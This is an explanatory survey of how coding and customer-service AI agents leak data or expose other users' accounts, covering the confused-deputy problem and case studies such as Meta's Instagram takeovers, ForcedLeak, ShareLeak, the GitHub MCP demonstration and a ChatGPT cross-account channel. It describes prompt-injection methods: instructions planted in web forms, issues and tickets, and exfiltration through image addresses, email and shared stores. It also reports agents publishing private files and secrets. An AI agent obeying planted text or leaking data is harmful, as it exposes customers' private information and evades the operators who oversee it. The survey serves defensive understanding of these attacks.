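# Data leakage and cross-user exposure by coding and customer-service agents

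## How an agent comes to hold other people's data

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools to carry out a task. These tools can run searches, query databases, change an account or run shell commands (typed instructions to a computer's operating system). Businesses use agents to answer customers and connect the agents to the systems that hold customer accounts. Programmers use agents to write code and give them access to databases and private repositories, which store a project's files and their history. In both settings, an agent working for one person can reach many people's data.

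*Data leakage* means that private data reaches anyone not entitled to it, by any route. *Cross-user exposure* means that an agent serving one person discloses or changes another person's data or account. The two overlap, but either can occur without the other. An agent that cancels another customer's order causes cross-user exposure even if no data leaks, while a coding agent that publishes its own user's passwords leaks data without affecting another user's data or account.

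In *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in agent systems, Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) observe that when chatbots only answered questions, an operator could protect privacy by filtering only the final answer. An agent reads from many stores at once and works in steps, so private data passes through its queries, retrieved rows and notes before any answer appears, and a filter on the answer catches little of it. An agent may also keep a memory from one session to the next, and it often holds broader permissions than its task requires.

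### The agent's loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a user's message. A program around the model first assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, a list of the available tools, the conversation so far and the new message. The model then either replies to the user or requests a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the program executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and runs the model again. The cycle repeats until the model replies, and a single turn of conversation can include hundreds of tool calls.

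The model itself never accesses a database directly. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, explains that the model emits a structured request, which the developer's code or Anthropic's servers carry out. Ordinary software therefore always sits between the model's request and a customer's record, and that software could reject the request. Many tools are connected through the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools and data sources. Codex runs its own shell tool in a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses a command can reach, but Bolin notes that tools from MCP servers run outside that sandbox and have to enforce their own limits. A developer can easily assume that the sandbox covers these tools too.

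The model receives everything it works from as one stream of text. Parts of that text are labelled. In OpenAI's interface, each item has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in decreasing order of priority) that indicates how much weight the content should have. These labels make the model more likely to follow one passage than another, but they don't enforce a separation between them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this with SQL, the language of database queries. A programmer can pass a customer's input to a database as a parameter, and the database engine will then never execute that input as a command. A language model does not separate input from commands in this way. It predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text so far, whoever wrote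 it.

*Prompt injection* exploits this by using text to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types the text to the agent, and indirect when the attacker plants it in material the agent reads. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV, which a recruiter's system then feeds to a model for scoring. The applicant doesn't need access to that system. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection the way parameterized queries eliminated SQL injection. This forecast is based on how present models process text, and training could still make the attack rarer.

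### Ana, Ben and the two repositories

Suppose Ana and Ben are customers of an online shop. The shop's support agent has tools that find a customer, list orders, cancel an order and change the email address on an account. All of these tools access the order database through one *service account*, a single credential that gives an application access to all its users' data. When Ana asks where her parcel is, the agent requests her order, and the database returns it because the credential is valid. The database would also return Ben's order, because the credential doesn't identify which customer is asking. OWASP, a foundation that publishes lists of common software flaws, classes this arrangement as excessive permissions. Its *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes an extension that serves one user but connects through a privileged account with access to everybody's files. The shop could instead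 use a *delegated token*, a credential that carries only the rights of the user the agent is serving. The database would then reject a request for Ben's order made with Ana's token, regardless of the model's output.

The model is involved in this exchange both before and after the database query. In *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV*, a study for the security company Trend Micro, Park built a test agent on a sample database and divided its work into four steps. The model classifies the question, then translates it into a database query. The database runs the query without the model, and the model turns the resulting rows into a readable answer. In the shop, the model's output therefore determines whose rows the agent requests and how much of them it repeats.

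The other example is a programmer who keeps two repositories. One is public, and any stranger may post an issue there (a bug report or a request for a change). The other is private and contains unreleased code and the passwords that the company's servers use. The programmer's coding agent holds one token that gives access to both. When the programmer asks it to work through the open issues, it reads text written by strangers while it can also read the private files and post comments on the public page. A public comment is an *outbound channel*, which is any way data can leave the agent's setting. Replies, emails and web requests are also outbound channels. A request to load a web page can carry data out because the address can contain it. The shop's agent has the simplest channel, its reply to whoever is typing.

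### Four routes to harm

The most familiar route is impersonation. Someone tells the shop's agent that he is Ben and gives a name and postcode that many of Ben's neighbours would also know. Human staff fall for this too. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of how well workplace agents judge what is appropriate in context, draws on cases from outside AI, including one in which a caller posed as an account holder at the bank Permanent TSB. With an agent, the claimed identity can also change partway through a conversation. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), a study of simulated customers, lists a distinct failure in which an agent authenticates one user, accepts an improper change of identity and then reveals someone else's account.

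An attacker can plant instructions for an agent without ever talking to it, and a user's ordinary request can then trigger them. In the coding example, a stranger posts an issue whose text directs the agent to the private repository. When the programmer asks for help with the issues, the agent reads this one, and the private files end up in a public comment. Shops have the same weakness wherever customers can write something that staff will later look up. In a scenario that Park describes, the attacker enters the text in a field for feedback or delivery instructions. When a support worker asks an assistant to summarise the customer's purchases, the assistant instead sends a fraudulent email to the worker's colleagues.

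A leak can also occur in systems that customers share, however well the model behaves. A company that runs agents for many customers may keep their conversation histories, stored files and agent memories on the same machines. If the partitions between customers fail, one customer's notes can appear in another's session. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) tested an agent memory without partitions on a simulated shop with 53 customers. In 86 of 115 tasks, the five notes retrieved from memory included another customer's record. This did little damage in the shop, where task scores stayed between 97 and 99 with or without the notes, and where the rules require a customer to authenticate before the agent acts. But the other customers' records were in the prompt, and a careless reply could have disclosed them.

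Finally, the agent may make a mistake without anyone attacking it. If two customers share a name and a postcode, the lookup may return the wrong one, and the agent may then cancel that person's order. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) produced this error by adding a customer with the same name and postcode to a standard retail test. A coding agent may also paste a password from a private repository into a public bug report because the password helps to explain the bug.

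A remedy for one of these routes can be useless against another, so it matters which one a leak took. Training a model to scrutinize requests from strangers does not repair a faulty partition, and a delegated token does not stop an impostor if the shop has already accepted him as Ben and issued him Ben's token.

For the routes that involve an attacker, researchers usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of attacks that produce the forbidden outcome. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing what they counted as an attack. Suppose a message extracts Ben's address one time in fifty. The rate per attempt is 2 percent. If an attacker sends fifty such messages in one session, each with an independent chance of success, the rate per session is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. A tester may instead count target behaviours (forbidden outcomes such as "reveals another customer's address")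 and mark each one as a failure if any attack ever produced it, in which case this agent fails on that behaviour.

### Disclosure and action

An agent discloses data when it tells Ana where Ben lives, and takes an action when it changes the email address on Ben's account or cancels his order. Disclosures and actions require different evidence, and the scoring in *DUMA-Bench* (2026), a set of security tests for agents, reflects this. In its spoofed-identity tests, the agent can grant refunds and update email addresses, and the scorer inspects the account records afterwards. In its oversharing tests, the agent handles customer files that mix shareable and restricted fields, and the scorer has to examine what the agent wrote as well as the records.

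Disclosure and action both belong among the severe outcomes, with neither ranked above the other, because one can lead to the other. Disclosure leaves the victim's account intact but is harder to reverse, since a shop can reinstate an order but cannot make anyone forget an address. Whoever controls the email address on Ben's account receives his password-reset links and can use them to get everything the account contains. Someone who learns an order number and postcode can give them to the next support agent, who will accept them as proof of identity.

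### The confused deputy

These examples share an underlying problem that programmers met long before language models. A *confused deputy* is a program that a user induces to exercise rights the user doesn't have. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which recounts an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, recorded statistics about its own use in a file in its home directory, so the operators had given it permission to write there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

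Hardy finds no faulty line of code, because the code was correct when it was written and became wrong only when the operators granted the licence. He traces the problem to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user who ran it and its own licence, with no way to specify which one it was using for a given file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but soon had programs that needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorise its use, so that a user cannot name a file without also having the right to hand it over.

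The shop's agent is in the compiler's position. Its service account corresponds to the compiler's licence and Ben's order to the billing file. When Ana types Ben's order number, she names an order that she could not open herself. The agent is easier to mislead than Hardy's compiler, because any text that a language model reads may mislead it, whereas a user could mislead the compiler only through the file name. This is why David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy". In May 2026 CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, issued guidance on agents with its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. TechInformed reports that the guidance describes a confused deputy and warns that the audit logs may look legitimate, since the action runs under the agent's trusted identity. The shop's log would show the support agent opening an order, which is part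 of its routine work.

*Broken object-level authorization*, a related flaw that also predates AI agents, is a server's failure to check that the requester may use the particular record requested. For example, Ana logs in to a website, replaces her order number with Ben's in the request, and the server sends Ben's order. OWASP ranks the flaw first among weaknesses in the interfaces through which programs exchange data, both in *API 01:2019 — Broken object level authorization* and in its 2023 successor. CISA's *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse* (2023), which uses the older name "insecure direct object reference", covers reading, changing and deleting other people's data. It cites a 2012 breach in which an intruder obtained the personal data of more than 100,000 mobile device owners, and a 2019 breach that exposed more than 800 million financial files. An agent placed in front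 of such a server has the same flaw. A service account can also introduce the flaw when the server itself is sound, because the server checks the agent's credential, which is valid for every record, and receives no indication that the request came from Ana.

There are three main views on where the missing check belongs. One is that developers should train the model to refuse impostors, planted instructions and any request for another person's data. Another is that servers should enforce the same permissions regardless of what the model writes. The third is that designers should restrict where data can flow, for instance by *information-flow control*, which labels data by origin and sensitivity and blocks any action that would send it where its label forbids.

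## Recorded cases in customer service

In the spring of 2026, strangers took over thousands of Instagram accounts through a support assistant run by Meta, Instagram's owner. A smaller leak at Sage, a British accounting-software company, also affected real customers. The other cases below are demonstrations by security researchers, most of whom attacked test systems they had built. The published reports of these demonstrations name no victims.

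### The Instagram account takeovers

In March 2026 Meta announced that it was extending AI support to every Facebook and Instagram account. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, one of the first reports of the attack, said the assistant could reset passwords and carry out other account maintenance. The tool involved, called High Touch Support by Meta, helps people who are locked out of their accounts. Users can ask it to send a password-reset link to their email address.

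Meta described the fault in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a June 5 letter to the attorney general of Nebraska. Before sending a password-reset link, the system should have compared the address the requester gave with the one on the account and rejected the request if they differed. It did not perform this check properly and sent the link to the requester's address. Whoever received the link could set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone.

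Meta also filed a notice in Maine. The entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to April 17 and its discovery to May 31, so attackers had more than six weeks before the breach was discovered. It lists 20,225 people affected, including 30 Maine residents. Nebraska had 37 affected residents.

An intruder could have read the account owner's contact details, date of birth and direct messages, and could have reached linked accounts. Meta wrote that it did not know what personal information, if any, the intruders had accessed. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) reports, based on internal Meta documents, that more than 3,500 accounts had their usernames taken over and changed. Intruders posted political messages on the Obama White House account, dormant since 2017, and on the account of a senior Space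 Force official. The hackers claimed that the short usernames they had seized were worth more than half a million dollars (Krebs on Security, 2026).

On the day it discovered the attack, Meta disabled the tool and cancelled every reset link the faulty code had produced. It then locked the affected accounts until their owners authenticated again, and told them to choose new passwords. It promised to repair the address check before relaunching the tool, and to review similar recovery processes on its other platforms. The wider AI support programme continued. In the documents Isaac and Tan saw, Meta staff recorded a decision to pause one experiment, a chat for forgotten Instagram passwords, and to leave all other products running.

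### Did anyone trick the chatbot?

Most press coverage described a chatbot that was easy to fool. Krebs on Security reported that instructions circulating on Telegram, a messaging service, showed how to "trick" the assistant. In the accompanying video, someone asks the assistant to link an account to a new email address, and the assistant sends that address a code that allows a password reset. Meta, however, said the tool itself "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the bug was in "a separate code path". A spokesperson told Isaac and Tan that some back-end checks had failed and that the AI agent was not the cause.

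Both accounts can be true. The requester in the video lied about owning the account, but otherwise asked for a service the assistant was meant to provide. A web form connected to the same code would presumably have sent the same link. The model probably had no way to detect the lie, since people who are locked out have often lost their old email address and give a new one in good faith. Comparing the new address with the old one requires no judgement and takes only a line or two of ordinary code.

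Meta's explanation is therefore plausible, but it relies on the company's own statement and on a narrow definition of "the tool" that excludes the code that carries out the tool's requests. Meta had connected an assistant that anyone could talk to without logging in to a function that hands over accounts. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* repeats a security blog's description of the attack as a confused deputy. The term fits because the system had the right to reset the password and did so for a requester who did not have that right. The Decoder also calls the attack prompt injection, which fits only loosely because the attackers did not need to override the assistant's instructions.

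The attackers probably did not bypass two-factor authentication, although The Decoder also reported that they bypassed it entirely. Meta wrote that an intruder could log in only where the owner had not enabled it, and the hackers who released the video said the same, according to Krebs on Security. Meta had reason to play the attack down and the hackers had reason to boast, so their agreement is good evidence. The confusion may have arisen because the system apparently sent reset links even for accounts with two-factor authentication, which stopped the intruder only at login.

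This may also explain why there are two totals. Isaac and Tan report that roughly 34,000 accounts were affected and that intruders breached 20,000 of them, a figure that matches Meta's filing. The other 14,000 could be accounts where the attackers reset the password but could not log in, although the article doesn't define "affected". Even the smaller total may be too high, because some of the people who reset a password and logged in may have been the rightful owners. Meta calls its state count an upper bound for this reason, and SecurityWeek applies the same caveat to the total. However, *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, published by this week in security, was the first report of the Maine filing and treated 20,225 as a minimum.

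The dates also conflict. The Decoder, citing the same security blog, reports that the method was first mentioned on Telegram in late March and that Meta released an emergency fix on May 29, two days before Meta says it discovered the problem. The March date is consistent with Meta's filing, since people may have discussed the method before anyone used it at scale. The May dates cannot both be right, and Meta's formal notice to a state is the more reliable source.

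### Sage Copilot: a leak with no attacker

In January 2025, a Sage customer asked Sage Copilot, an assistant then in early access, for a list of recent invoices. An unnamed source told the technology news site The Register that the assistant had pulled in data from other customers' accounts along with the customer's own. According to Landymore's *Accounting Firm's AI Caught Telling Customers About Each Others' Financial Records*, the customer reported the problem and Sage took the assistant offline for several hours. Vumetric's *Sage Copilot grounded briefly to fix AI misbehavior* (2025) reproduces the opening of The Register's report, including Sage's confirmation of the suspension.

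A Sage spokesperson called the leak a "minor issue" that had shown "unrelated business information to a very small number of customers", and added, "At no point were any invoices exposed." The source and the company disagree about what kind of data appeared, and no public evidence settles the question. They agree that some customers saw information belonging to others, and that nobody had tried to obtain it.

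Neither report gives a cause, so it is hard to draw a lesson about prevention. A delegated token would have stopped the assistant if it was searching too widely through a service account, but might have made no difference if Sage's servers had mixed up different customers' stored data before the assistant read it.

### Salesforce Agentforce: ForcedLeak and PipeLeak

Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which companies use to keep records of their customers and prospects. Its Agentforce platform is for building agents that work with those records. In 2025 the security company Noma found a flaw in Agentforce that could let attackers extract the records through a form that many companies put on their public websites, where anyone interested in a product can leave their details. Noma named the flaw ForcedLeak and reported it on July 28. The flaw scored 9.4 out of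 10 on the industry's usual severity scale, according to The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025).

The trade site Salesforce Ben describes how the attack works. The attacker submits the form with instructions in the description field, and the submission becomes a sales lead in the CRM. Later, an employee asks the agent an ordinary question about that lead. The agent follows both the employee's request and the planted instructions, and queries the CRM for information on other leads. It then produces a request for an image on a server the attacker controls, with the data written into the image's address. In its proof of concept, Noma used its own server and logged what arrived.

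Salesforce closed this outbound channel. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that by September 8 the company had begun enforcing a list of trusted web addresses, so agents could no longer send output anywhere else. Salesforce also regained control of an expired domain that, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, attackers could have exploited. A list of trusted addresses protects data only while every address on it has a trustworthy owner, and anyone may be able to register a lapsed domain.

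In April 2026 another security company, Capsule, published an attack called PipeLeak, which began with the same kind of public form and needed no login. The agent sent the CRM records out through its email tool, which the fix's list of web addresses did not cover. VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026) reports that Capsule found no limit on how much the agent would send, and that the employee whose question triggered the attack saw no sign that data had been sent out.

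Reports differ on whether Salesforce has fixed this second channel. VentureBeat, relying on Capsule, wrote on April 15 that Salesforce had closed the web route but not the email route, had published no advisory, and recommended having a person approve the agent's actions. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026), from the same month, lists PipeLeak among the flaws the two companies had patched. Salesforce may have fixed the email route between the two reports, or Security Boulevard may have counted the recommendation as a patch.

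### Microsoft Copilot Studio

Microsoft promoted Copilot Studio, its platform for building agents, with a customer-service agent built by the consultancy McKinsey. *A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025) describes how the security company Zenity built a replica of that agent and attacked it. The replica monitored an inbox and forwarded customers' requests to the right employee, using a file that listed which employee handled which account. It could also look up customer records in a Salesforce CRM.

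Anyone could email the replica agent, and each email triggered it. When Sharbat emailed it instructions, it sent back the whole file of account owners. A second message got him dozens of complete customer records, as many as would fit in one email. No employee had to do anything, whereas ForcedLeak worked only after someone asked about the lead. The replica's file held only about ten rows, but Sharbat estimates that an agent of this kind could leak about a hundred at a time. McKinsey's own agent might not have done the same, since the replica was simpler and Zenity chose its settings.

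Zenity reported the flaw to Microsoft on February 21, 2025. Microsoft rated it critical, paid an $8,000 reward and issued a fix on April 24, after which the same messages no longer worked. Microsoft did not explain the fix, but Zenity concluded from its own tests that it was mainly a classifier, a program that tries to recognise malicious text and keep it from the agent. Sharbat considers this inadequate because an attacker can phrase the same instruction in endless ways. He advises companies to specify which addresses can start an agent, although a support desk that serves the public can hardly do that.

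Seven months after that fix, on November 24, 2025, Capsule found another way into agents built on the same platform, through a public comment field in a form on SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing documents and lists. In Capsule's test, the comment reached the model unfiltered, alongside the agent's own instructions. The agent then searched the connected SharePoint lists for customer data and emailed what it found to an outside address through Outlook. Capsule named the flaw ShareLeak.

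VentureBeat reports that two safeguards failed to prevent the leak during the test. Microsoft's safety system flagged the request as suspicious, but the data still went out. The data-loss prevention software, which is meant to stop sensitive material from leaving a company, did not react because the agent had permission to send email through Outlook and the message looked like authorized work. Readers could take VentureBeat's headline to mean that data kept leaking after Microsoft's patch of January 15, 2026, but the article describes only the test that led to the patch.

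Microsoft entered ShareLeak in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2026-21520, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. The entry, MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), classifies the flaw as command injection. In an assessment included in the entry and dated January 24, CISA listed no known exploitation and judged that an attacker could automate the attack. A STAR Labs page on the flaw (2026) credits Capsule with the discovery, which links the catalogue entry to Capsule's report.

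Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes a third Copilot Studio test, in which the security company's researchers built a travel-booking agent and used prompt injection to get past its identity checks. The agent both disclosed several customers' records, including credit card details, and reduced the price of a trip to zero. The customers were invented, as Petri reports in *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents*.

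### ServiceNow: agents that enlist other agents

Companies use ServiceNow's software to manage support tickets, and its agents can hand work to one another. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni tested what happens when an agent reads a ticket written by an attacker. He set up two of ServiceNow's standard agents so that only an administrator could use them. One read tickets to categorise them, and the other could read, create and change records. He then created a user who could submit tickets but not read anyone else's.

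That user submitted a ticket containing instructions to copy another ticket's contents into it. When the administrator asked the first agent to categorise the ticket, the agent enlisted the second, which fetched the other ticket and pasted its contents into the attacker's. The attacker then opened his own ticket and read them. The data never left ServiceNow, so a filter on outgoing email or web requests would not have stopped the leak. In other tests, Costello got agents to email records out and to give an attacker the administrator role. ServiceNow's own protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

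The case also shows a limit of delegated tokens. By default, these agents ran with the permissions of whoever started the conversation, rather than through a service account with access to everything. Here an administrator, who was entitled to read both tickets, had started it. The same rule would have blocked the attacker if he had started the agent himself. Delegation helps stop one customer from requesting another's data, but it does little to protect that data when a privileged employee's agent reads text that a stranger wrote.

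Costello traced the problem to ServiceNow's default settings, which group agents on the same channel into one team and let each find the others. He recommends separating agents with different duties and requiring a person to supervise any tool that changes records or sends email. He says in The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (2025) that the finding "isn't a bug in the AI", and ServiceNow replied that the behaviour was intended. The company revised its documentation and emailed customers about the risk. The feature was still on by default when AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* appeared in early 2026.

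### Agents that accept the wrong identity

Costello's team found a second flaw in ServiceNow, which they named BodySnatcher. A feature that linked accounts automatically let an attacker impersonate a person whose email address they knew. AdExchanger reports that ServiceNow fixed the flaw quickly. As in Meta's case, the software accepted an email address as proof of identity without checking that it belonged to the person using it.

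Such mistakes seem to occur well beyond two companies. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) is a write-up of a talk at DEF CON 34, a hacker conference. In the talk, Inti De Ceukelaire of the security company Intigriti described attacks on support agents that had earned more than $50,000 in bug bounties, which companies pay to people who report flaws. The work had taken him only a few weekends, without automated scanning tools.

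Several of the flaws concern email. Some agents use the sender's address, which a sender can falsify, to decide whose account to open. A mail server may authenticate one address in a message while the agent looks up the account under a different one. The message then passes the check, and the agent sends the victim's data to the attacker. In a related flaw, a form of broken object-level authorization, the attacker logs in as themselves. If two pieces of software interpret the same customer identifier differently, one can approve access to the attacker's own account while the other returns the victim's profile.

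One agent limited how many times a person could guess a verification code, but it did not reliably track guesses by account, so an attacker could gain extra guesses. Companies also run automated phone lines alongside their agents, and these sometimes accept proof of identity that is easy to guess or fake. An attacker blocked by a strict agent can then reach the same account by phone.

In all of these cases the fault is in the software around the model, so a more suspicious model would not help much. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire also describe flaws that involve the model's judgement about its sources. An agent that monitors a support inbox also receives the login codes that other services send to the company, and an attacker can get it to pass one on. Some agents treat comments on the company's public forum as official policy. Others accept a forged record of an earlier approval, which in one example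 leads to a $4,200 refund.

The bounties are good evidence that the flaws were real, because companies rarely pay for findings they don't believe. But it is hard to judge from them how common such flaws are, since failed attacks don't earn bounties.

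## Recorded cases in coding and code execution

Coding agents have leaked private files, database records, passwords and screenshots. In some cases the agent had read text that a stranger planted, and in others it leaked data during ordinary work with no attacker involved. Security companies made most of the findings, and many sell protection for agents, so they have a commercial reason to look for alarming results. Several software vendors have nevertheless confirmed the faults by fixing them or paying for the reports. The attacks were demonstrations, mostly on test accounts, but the leaks without an attacker exposed real companies' data.

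### The GitHub MCP demonstration

GitHub is a website where programmers store and share repositories. Its MCP server lets an agent read and change whatever the user's access token covers. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) reports a working version of the attack described earlier, in which one token covers a programmer's public and private repositories.

The researchers, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, set up a GitHub account with a public repository for a simple Pacman game and several private repositories. They connected the account to Anthropic's Claude Desktop application, running the Claude 4 Opus model. They posted an issue containing instructions for an agent on the public repository. Then, acting as the account's owner, they asked the agent to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted issue, collected information from the private repositories and put it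 in a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) on the public repository. Anyone could then read the names of the owner's private projects, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

GitHub's server code was not faulty. It returned files the owner was allowed to read and accepted a pull request the owner was allowed to make. Invariant Labs therefore concludes that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching the server. As in the ServiceNow test, a delegated token would not have helped, because the agent was already using the rights of the one person it served.

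A token that covered only the Pacman repository would have prevented this leak, because the agent could not have opened the owner's other repositories. Invariant Labs considers such fixed limits too rigid for agents and recommends a rule that confines each session to one repository, which its own product can enforce. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* describes another proposal, an optional filter that shows the agent only text from people who can already change the repository. The filter would have excluded the planted issue, but also most bug reports from outsiders, which are the main reason to have a public issue page.

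Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so an attentive owner could have stopped the attack. The researchers say many users choose "always allow" instead. They report one successful attack on a 2025 model but no success rate, so their result shows that the leak was possible but not how often it would happen.

### GitLost: a workflow that starts itself

The attack in the GitHub MCP demonstration worked only after the owner asked the agent for help. *GitLost*, published on July 6, 2026 by Levi of Noma, the company that found ForcedLeak, describes an attack that needs no such request. The attack targets GitHub Agentic Workflows, a feature that lets a team write instructions for an agent in plain language and has GitHub run the agent whenever a chosen event occurs in a repository.

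The attack depended on how the team had configured the workflow. The agent started when an issue was assigned to a person, and it read the issue's title and text. It could reply with a public comment and read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. Levi posted an issue that looked like a request from a sales executive, and an automation assigned it. The agent then fetched the introductory files from one public and one private repository and published their contents in a comment. The attacker needed no credentials and did nothing beyond posting the issue.

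Access to other repositories is the hardest of these settings to justify, because an agent that answers issues on one public project seldom needs to read a company's private code. Without that access, the planted instructions could not have made the agent fetch anything private. The event that triggered the agent mattered less, since Levi got the same result with other triggers. GitHub's safeguards against this kind of leak failed when he varied the wording of the issue.

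Noma calls the vulnerability critical, but the private file Noma exposed came from its own test repository, and nobody has publicly confirmed an attack on a real organisation. The severity rating describes the damage an attack could do to an exposed organisation, but the number of organisations that combine these settings is unknown.

### A database reached through a support ticket

A similar attack can expose a database instead of a private repository. Supabase hosts databases for application developers, and its MCP server lets a coding agent query them. In 2025 the security company General Analysis demonstrated such an attack in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. It built a sample support system that stored customers' tickets and a private table of access tokens in the same database. The attacker submitted a ticket containing instructions for the developer's agent. When the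 developer later asked Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to show the latest tickets, the agent read the private table and wrote its contents into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read them as an ordinary customer.

Supabase databases can use row-level security rules to control which rows each user may read. These rules had no effect in the test because the agent connected through a service account, whose "service role" key bypasses them.

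Supabase's engineers replied that their documentation encouraged read-only access and that they had begun to wrap query results in text that discourages the model from obeying instructions in the data. They described both as mitigations and did not claim to have solved prompt injection. With read-only access, the agent in this test could not have leaked the tokens by writing them to the ticket. It could still have read them, and a coding agent often has other ways to send data out.

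### Build pipelines: safe steps that add up to a leak

Software teams test and package each code change in automated pipelines, and some now let an agent handle incoming pull requests in them. These pipelines often hold secrets (passwords, access tokens and cryptographic keys). Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* reports that in 2026 Elad Meged of Novee Security tested the agents that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI run on their own repositories by attacking them.

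Anthropic's pipeline disclosed secrets in an attack that began with a pull request whose description looked like a bug report. The agent took shell commands from the description, got approval to run them and posted the output on the public thread.

The leak occurred because the software approved the command without checking where its output would go. Both decisions were reasonable separately. A pipeline can sensibly approve a command that only reads a file without asking a person, because the command cannot damage anything, and the output is posted because the project's maintainers want to see what the agent did. Meged blames the harness, the program around the model, and regards prompt injection as only the entry point. He recommends that the harness check again when a later step uses the result, since a command that was safe to run may produce output that is unsafe to publish.

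Anthropic fixed each flaw he reported and paid him bounties, but he kept finding new flaws. In the last round he recovered secrets without connecting to an outside server, writing any files or leaving a trace in the logs. He thinks each fix corrected a specific flaw without changing the assumption behind it, though he does not consider the fixes careless.

Meged found related faults at the other two companies. Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent that runs from the command line, did not enforce a restriction when a command ran, even though the operator had configured it and followed Google's advice for handling untrusted text. Google's security advisory lists the severity as 10.0, the maximum. The problem with OpenAI's Codex arose in workflows whose stages share a workspace, where a later stage trusted material left by an earlier one. Help Net Security specifically mentions recovered secrets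 only in Anthropic's case. The account of all three cases is largely Meged's own, and the best independent support for it is Google's advisory and Anthropic's payments.

### ChatGPT accounts that shared a package service

ChatGPT runs code in containers, which are isolated environments meant to keep each user's work separate. On September 8, 2026, the security company Check Point published a report showing that containers from different accounts could exchange data (listed in OffSeq's *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*, 2026). The attack required both this failure of isolation and prompt injection.

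The isolation failed at a service that all the containers used. The containers had no direct internet access, so they fetched software packages from an internal store that OpenAI ran on JFrog Artifactory. IlSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account* explains that each container's credentials let it write to the store as well as read from it. A container could attach a short note to a stored item, and another user's container could read the note. Check Point confirmed this with two accounts. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, Check Point could also pass larger amounts of data by splitting them across several notes.

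By itself, this channel only let two willing accounts exchange messages, but prompt injection made an unwilling account take part. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) lists three ways an attacker could get an instruction into the victim's session: the victim could paste in a prompt, open a shared conversation, or use a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that another user has configured. When the victim then sent an ordinary message, ChatGPT answered it, but also looked in the package store for a command from the attacker, carried it out and left the result in the store.

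In Check Point's demonstration, the command was to fetch email from the victim's connected Gmail account. The victim saw a normal answer. According to Mynavi News' *ChatGPTを悪用して他人のGmailを秘密裏に閲覧、OpenAIが対策を実施* (2026), the only visible trace was a small label that appeared after ChatGPT had read the messages, indicating that it had used Gmail.

The attack required the victim to bring the attacker's instruction into a session, and the attacker could then reach only that conversation and the services connected to the session. TechRadar's headline might suggest that an attacker could pick any account and read its mail, but this was not possible. Neither TechRadar nor eSecurity Planet mentions a real victim. OpenAI has shut down the package store involved, and the channel no longer worked when Check Point completed its report.

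Read-only credentials for the store would have closed this channel without any change to the model. They would not have stopped the victim's session from following the planted instruction, and researchers had already found other ways to get data out. In March 2026, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* described a hidden path from the same code environment to the public internet. eSecurity Planet also describes ShadowLeak, a 2025 demonstration by the security company Radware in which a malicious email caused ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to send the contents of an inbox to the attacker's server.

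Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* reported an earlier, more limited isolation flaw, in which all the custom GPTs one person used shared a container, so each could read and overwrite the others' files. Different users still had separate containers, and OpenAI fixed the flaw in May 2024. The 2026 flaw crossed the boundary between users despite their separate containers, because those containers relied on the same service.

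### Screenshots that agents published

Agents have also exposed data with no reported attacker. *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) reports, citing an article in The Information, that an in-house agent at Meta caused a critical security incident in March 2026 by exposing sensitive user data to unauthorized people. Tangermann gives no cause, duration or number of users, so the incident is weak evidence for any particular safeguard.

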